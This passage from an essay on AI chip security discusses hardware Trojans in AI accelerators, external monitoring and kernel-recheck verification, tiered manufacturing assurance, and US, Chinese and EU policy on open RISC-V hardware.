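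Current AI chips would probably not be secure enough even if nobody had tampered with them. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for attestation and protected computing. They add that leading AI chips lack a region used only for security, and that NVIDIA's GPU system processor also handles other tasks. An attacker who could exploit an accidental flaw would normally do that rather than insert a Trojan. Replacing four million accelerators at $30,000 each to fix a flaw would cost $120 billion.

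Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that monitor the accelerators from outside. Both sides would use the same simple, open design and take apart a random sample of the devices. These devices seem the most promising place for an open core. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a separate governance processor can be much slower than the AI chip, and estimates that adding one in a tamper-proof enclosure would take one to three years. A slow processor can use a core like Ibex, which is small enough that a nearly complete proof is feasible. It may also be possible to make the processor on an older process, where infrared imaging shows much more.

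However, an outside device captures less information. A device that records traffic between servers at 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only a sample or analyse the data as it arrives. It also can't observe work that stays inside one accelerator.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that experts from rival states share source code, review each design decision together, and investigate any suspicious choice that the designers can't justify. A competent attacker would prepare a justification, as in the example of the two removed safeguards. But these reviewers would have far more time and motivation than a volunteer reading a pull request, and each side would be looking for the other's Trojans.

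### Checking the work instead of the whole chip

Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the instructions themselves. A device would record some of the GPU kernels, the small programs that an accelerator runs, with their inputs and outputs. Trusted chips would then rerun a random sample of these kernels to check whether each instruction behaved as documented.

The biggest weakness of ordinary testing is that the tester has to guess the trigger. Checking recorded work avoids this because the recorded inputs already include the secret value the attacker supplied. Repeating the affected kernel on a clean chip therefore gives a different result, even if the checker doesn't know that a trigger exists.

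Repeating a random sample of kernels is more likely to expose a Trojan the more often the attacker uses it. If the checker repeats 1% of the kernels, a Trojan that alters 300 results has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, while one that acts only once has a 99% chance. The check is therefore much better at catching a state that secretly runs a different workload for months than at catching a one-off theft.

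This check would miss a Trojan that copies the weights while returning correct results. The recording device must also be trustworthy, and the trusted chips must not have the same Trojan, so Baker and colleagues suggest using chips from different suppliers. Small numerical differences between chips can cause false alarms, although Baker and colleagues think controlling this randomness adds little overhead when a model is only answering requests.

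### Tiers, neutral verifiers and shared data

The University of Oxford's AI governance initiative has proposed checks on the manufacturing itself. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, set out a threat model covering design through manufacturing and identify the attacks with the greatest impact. They evaluate existing countermeasures and conclude that "no single technique provides sufficient protection". The evidence from open processors supports the same conclusion.

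They recommend combining several defences and setting the level of assurance by how critical a chip is. This makes sense because the most thorough checks are too slow and expensive for every chip. For an AI server, one could imagine three tiers:

- The security block and anything that can change its measurements would get a proof, a reproducible build and microscope inspection of a sample.
- The accelerator and its controllers would get equivalence checking, infrared images of every chip and repeated samples of recorded work.
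- Simple parts such as voltage regulators would get purchase records and ordinary tests.

Deciding what counts as critical is difficult. A tampered voltage regulator can't read model weights, but it could still switch the server off.

Ilhan and colleagues also want neutral third parties to do the verification. A neutral authority could examine the files that companies keep secret from buyers and publish only the result. Rival states might both accept such an authority, even though neither would accept unrestricted inspection by the other. But the authority would become a valuable target because it would hold or see the secrets of competing companies.

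To reduce that risk, they propose sharing data in ways that preserve privacy. A foundry might run an agreed comparison on its own premises and reveal only whether a chip matched its layout. But somebody has to trust the computer that runs the comparison. Baker and colleagues point out that confidentiality technology in general is secure only if the verifier has other reasons to trust the hardware it runs on. The first trusted computers would probably have to be simple machines that both sides inspect directly.

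Ilhan works at ASML, which supplies manufacturing equipment to the major chipmakers, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Aytunç Ilhan*. The proposal therefore has some industry experience behind it, but foundries would still have to agree to it. The best time to ask them may be while only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that this concentration could weaken enough to erode the leverage it provides by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one.

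### Does open hardware favour China?

Switzer, who was on leave from the US State Department at the time, argues in *The Next Pandemic Could Be Digital* (2023) that open hardware gives China new means of attack. He says open designs turn hardware into a commodity that buyers get from the cheapest supplier, often one in China. Parts become hard to trace to their factories, and no single company is responsible for security. Chinese law also requires companies to help the intelligence services when asked. He suggests that Beijing's interest in RISC-V may stem partly from a wish to plant flaws at the design stage.

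He recommends buying core digital infrastructure from trusted suppliers, requiring companies to disclose where their hardware comes from, setting security standards, and investigating open hardware from "countries of concern" as a step towards blocking imports.

To illustrate the danger, Switzer imagines a crisis in 2028 in which hidden switches in voltage regulators from hundreds of Chinese factories disable about 40% of American cloud storage and processing. Replacing the parts would take 12 to 18 months, if anyone else could make them.

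This scenario is a reasonable warning about depending on one country's factories, but the risk has little to do with whether the design is open. A factory could put the same switch in a regulator with a secret design, and inspectors would be even less likely to find it. Switzer's strongest evidence, on China's manufacturing share and intelligence law, also concerns who makes the hardware. He gives no example of a Chinese contributor inserting a Trojan into a public core.

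His claim that secrecy has protected closed processors is also weak. Domas found hidden instructions in closed x86 chips without any source code. *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024) describes the Management Engine, a closed subsystem with broad access to Intel-based computers. Outsiders could not audit its code, and researchers have found exploitable flaws in it. In the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, Google and Microsoft argue that openness makes Caliptra more secure, and a Google engineer says a community can "collectively harden" a shared block. That only works if qualified people review the contributions, as the rules for accepting them show.

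Sahu found very few publicly confirmed backdoors in chips of any kind. Backdoors may be rare because discovery would seriously harm the attacker, or they may be hard to detect, look like accidents or go unreported. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence against a widespread campaign, but very little evidence that a particular chip is clean.

Trusted suppliers would help against the threat that worries Switzer most. An import limit stops a tampered part at the border even if no test can detect the Trojan. But Matthew Hicks, who helped develop unused circuit identification, told Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that it would be "unrealistic" to assume a factory in the United States was free of spies. The standards agency NIST notes that most chip design companies rely on foundries abroad, especially for the most advanced chips. The United States can't quickly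 move all of that production home.

Restricting who may contribute to open designs would help much less. A contributor working for a government can use a false name or an employer in another country, as Jia Tan's fake identity suggests. The restriction would also remove honest reviewers, and it would not stop a foundry from altering the finished layout. It would be better to pay people to review and formally verify the few public cores that security depends on.

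US defence policy seems to be moving towards checking evidence as well as suppliers. The chip-technology company Rambus describes new guidance from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) that aims to assure chips made outside its accredited "trusted" suppliers. The guidance considers attacks at any stage from the first design requirements onwards. Rambus sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such guidance, but the approach fits the evidence better than relying on accreditation alone.

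### What governments have done about RISC-V

The US government has hesitated to restrict work on RISC-V itself. In 2023, members of Congress from both parties urged the Commerce Department to restrict cooperation with China on RISC-V. One proposal would have required Americans to get an export licence before working on RISC-V with Chinese organisations. In April 2024, the department told lawmakers that it was reviewing the risks. American companies were still taking part openly in 2025, when NVIDIA announced its CUDA plans at a RISC-V conference in China.

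A licence requirement would be hard to enforce against a public specification. RISC-V International had already moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland, and Switzer reports that it did so to keep members clear of American restrictions on technology transfer. Chinese engineers could keep using everything already published, while American engineers might lose their influence over future versions of the specification.

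China sees RISC-V as a way to depend less on x86 and Arm, which are controlled by companies subject to foreign export controls. Its government helped found an alliance of Chinese companies and institutes to promote the ISA. In March 2025, Reuters reported that eight government bodies were drafting guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V chips nationwide. China also has reason to worry about Trojans, because a Chinese company that adopts a foreign core has as much difficulty checking it as an American company does.

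The European Union funds RISC-V for similar reasons of independence. Its DARE project, which began in 2025 with a budget of €240 million, is developing RISC-V processors and AI accelerators for supercomputers. Unlike the proposals in Congress, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, places security duties on companies that sell digital products in the EU, including processors with security functions, wherever the design came from. This makes the seller responsible for a chip built from a public core, although the act doesn't require the seller to show that the silicon matches the published source.
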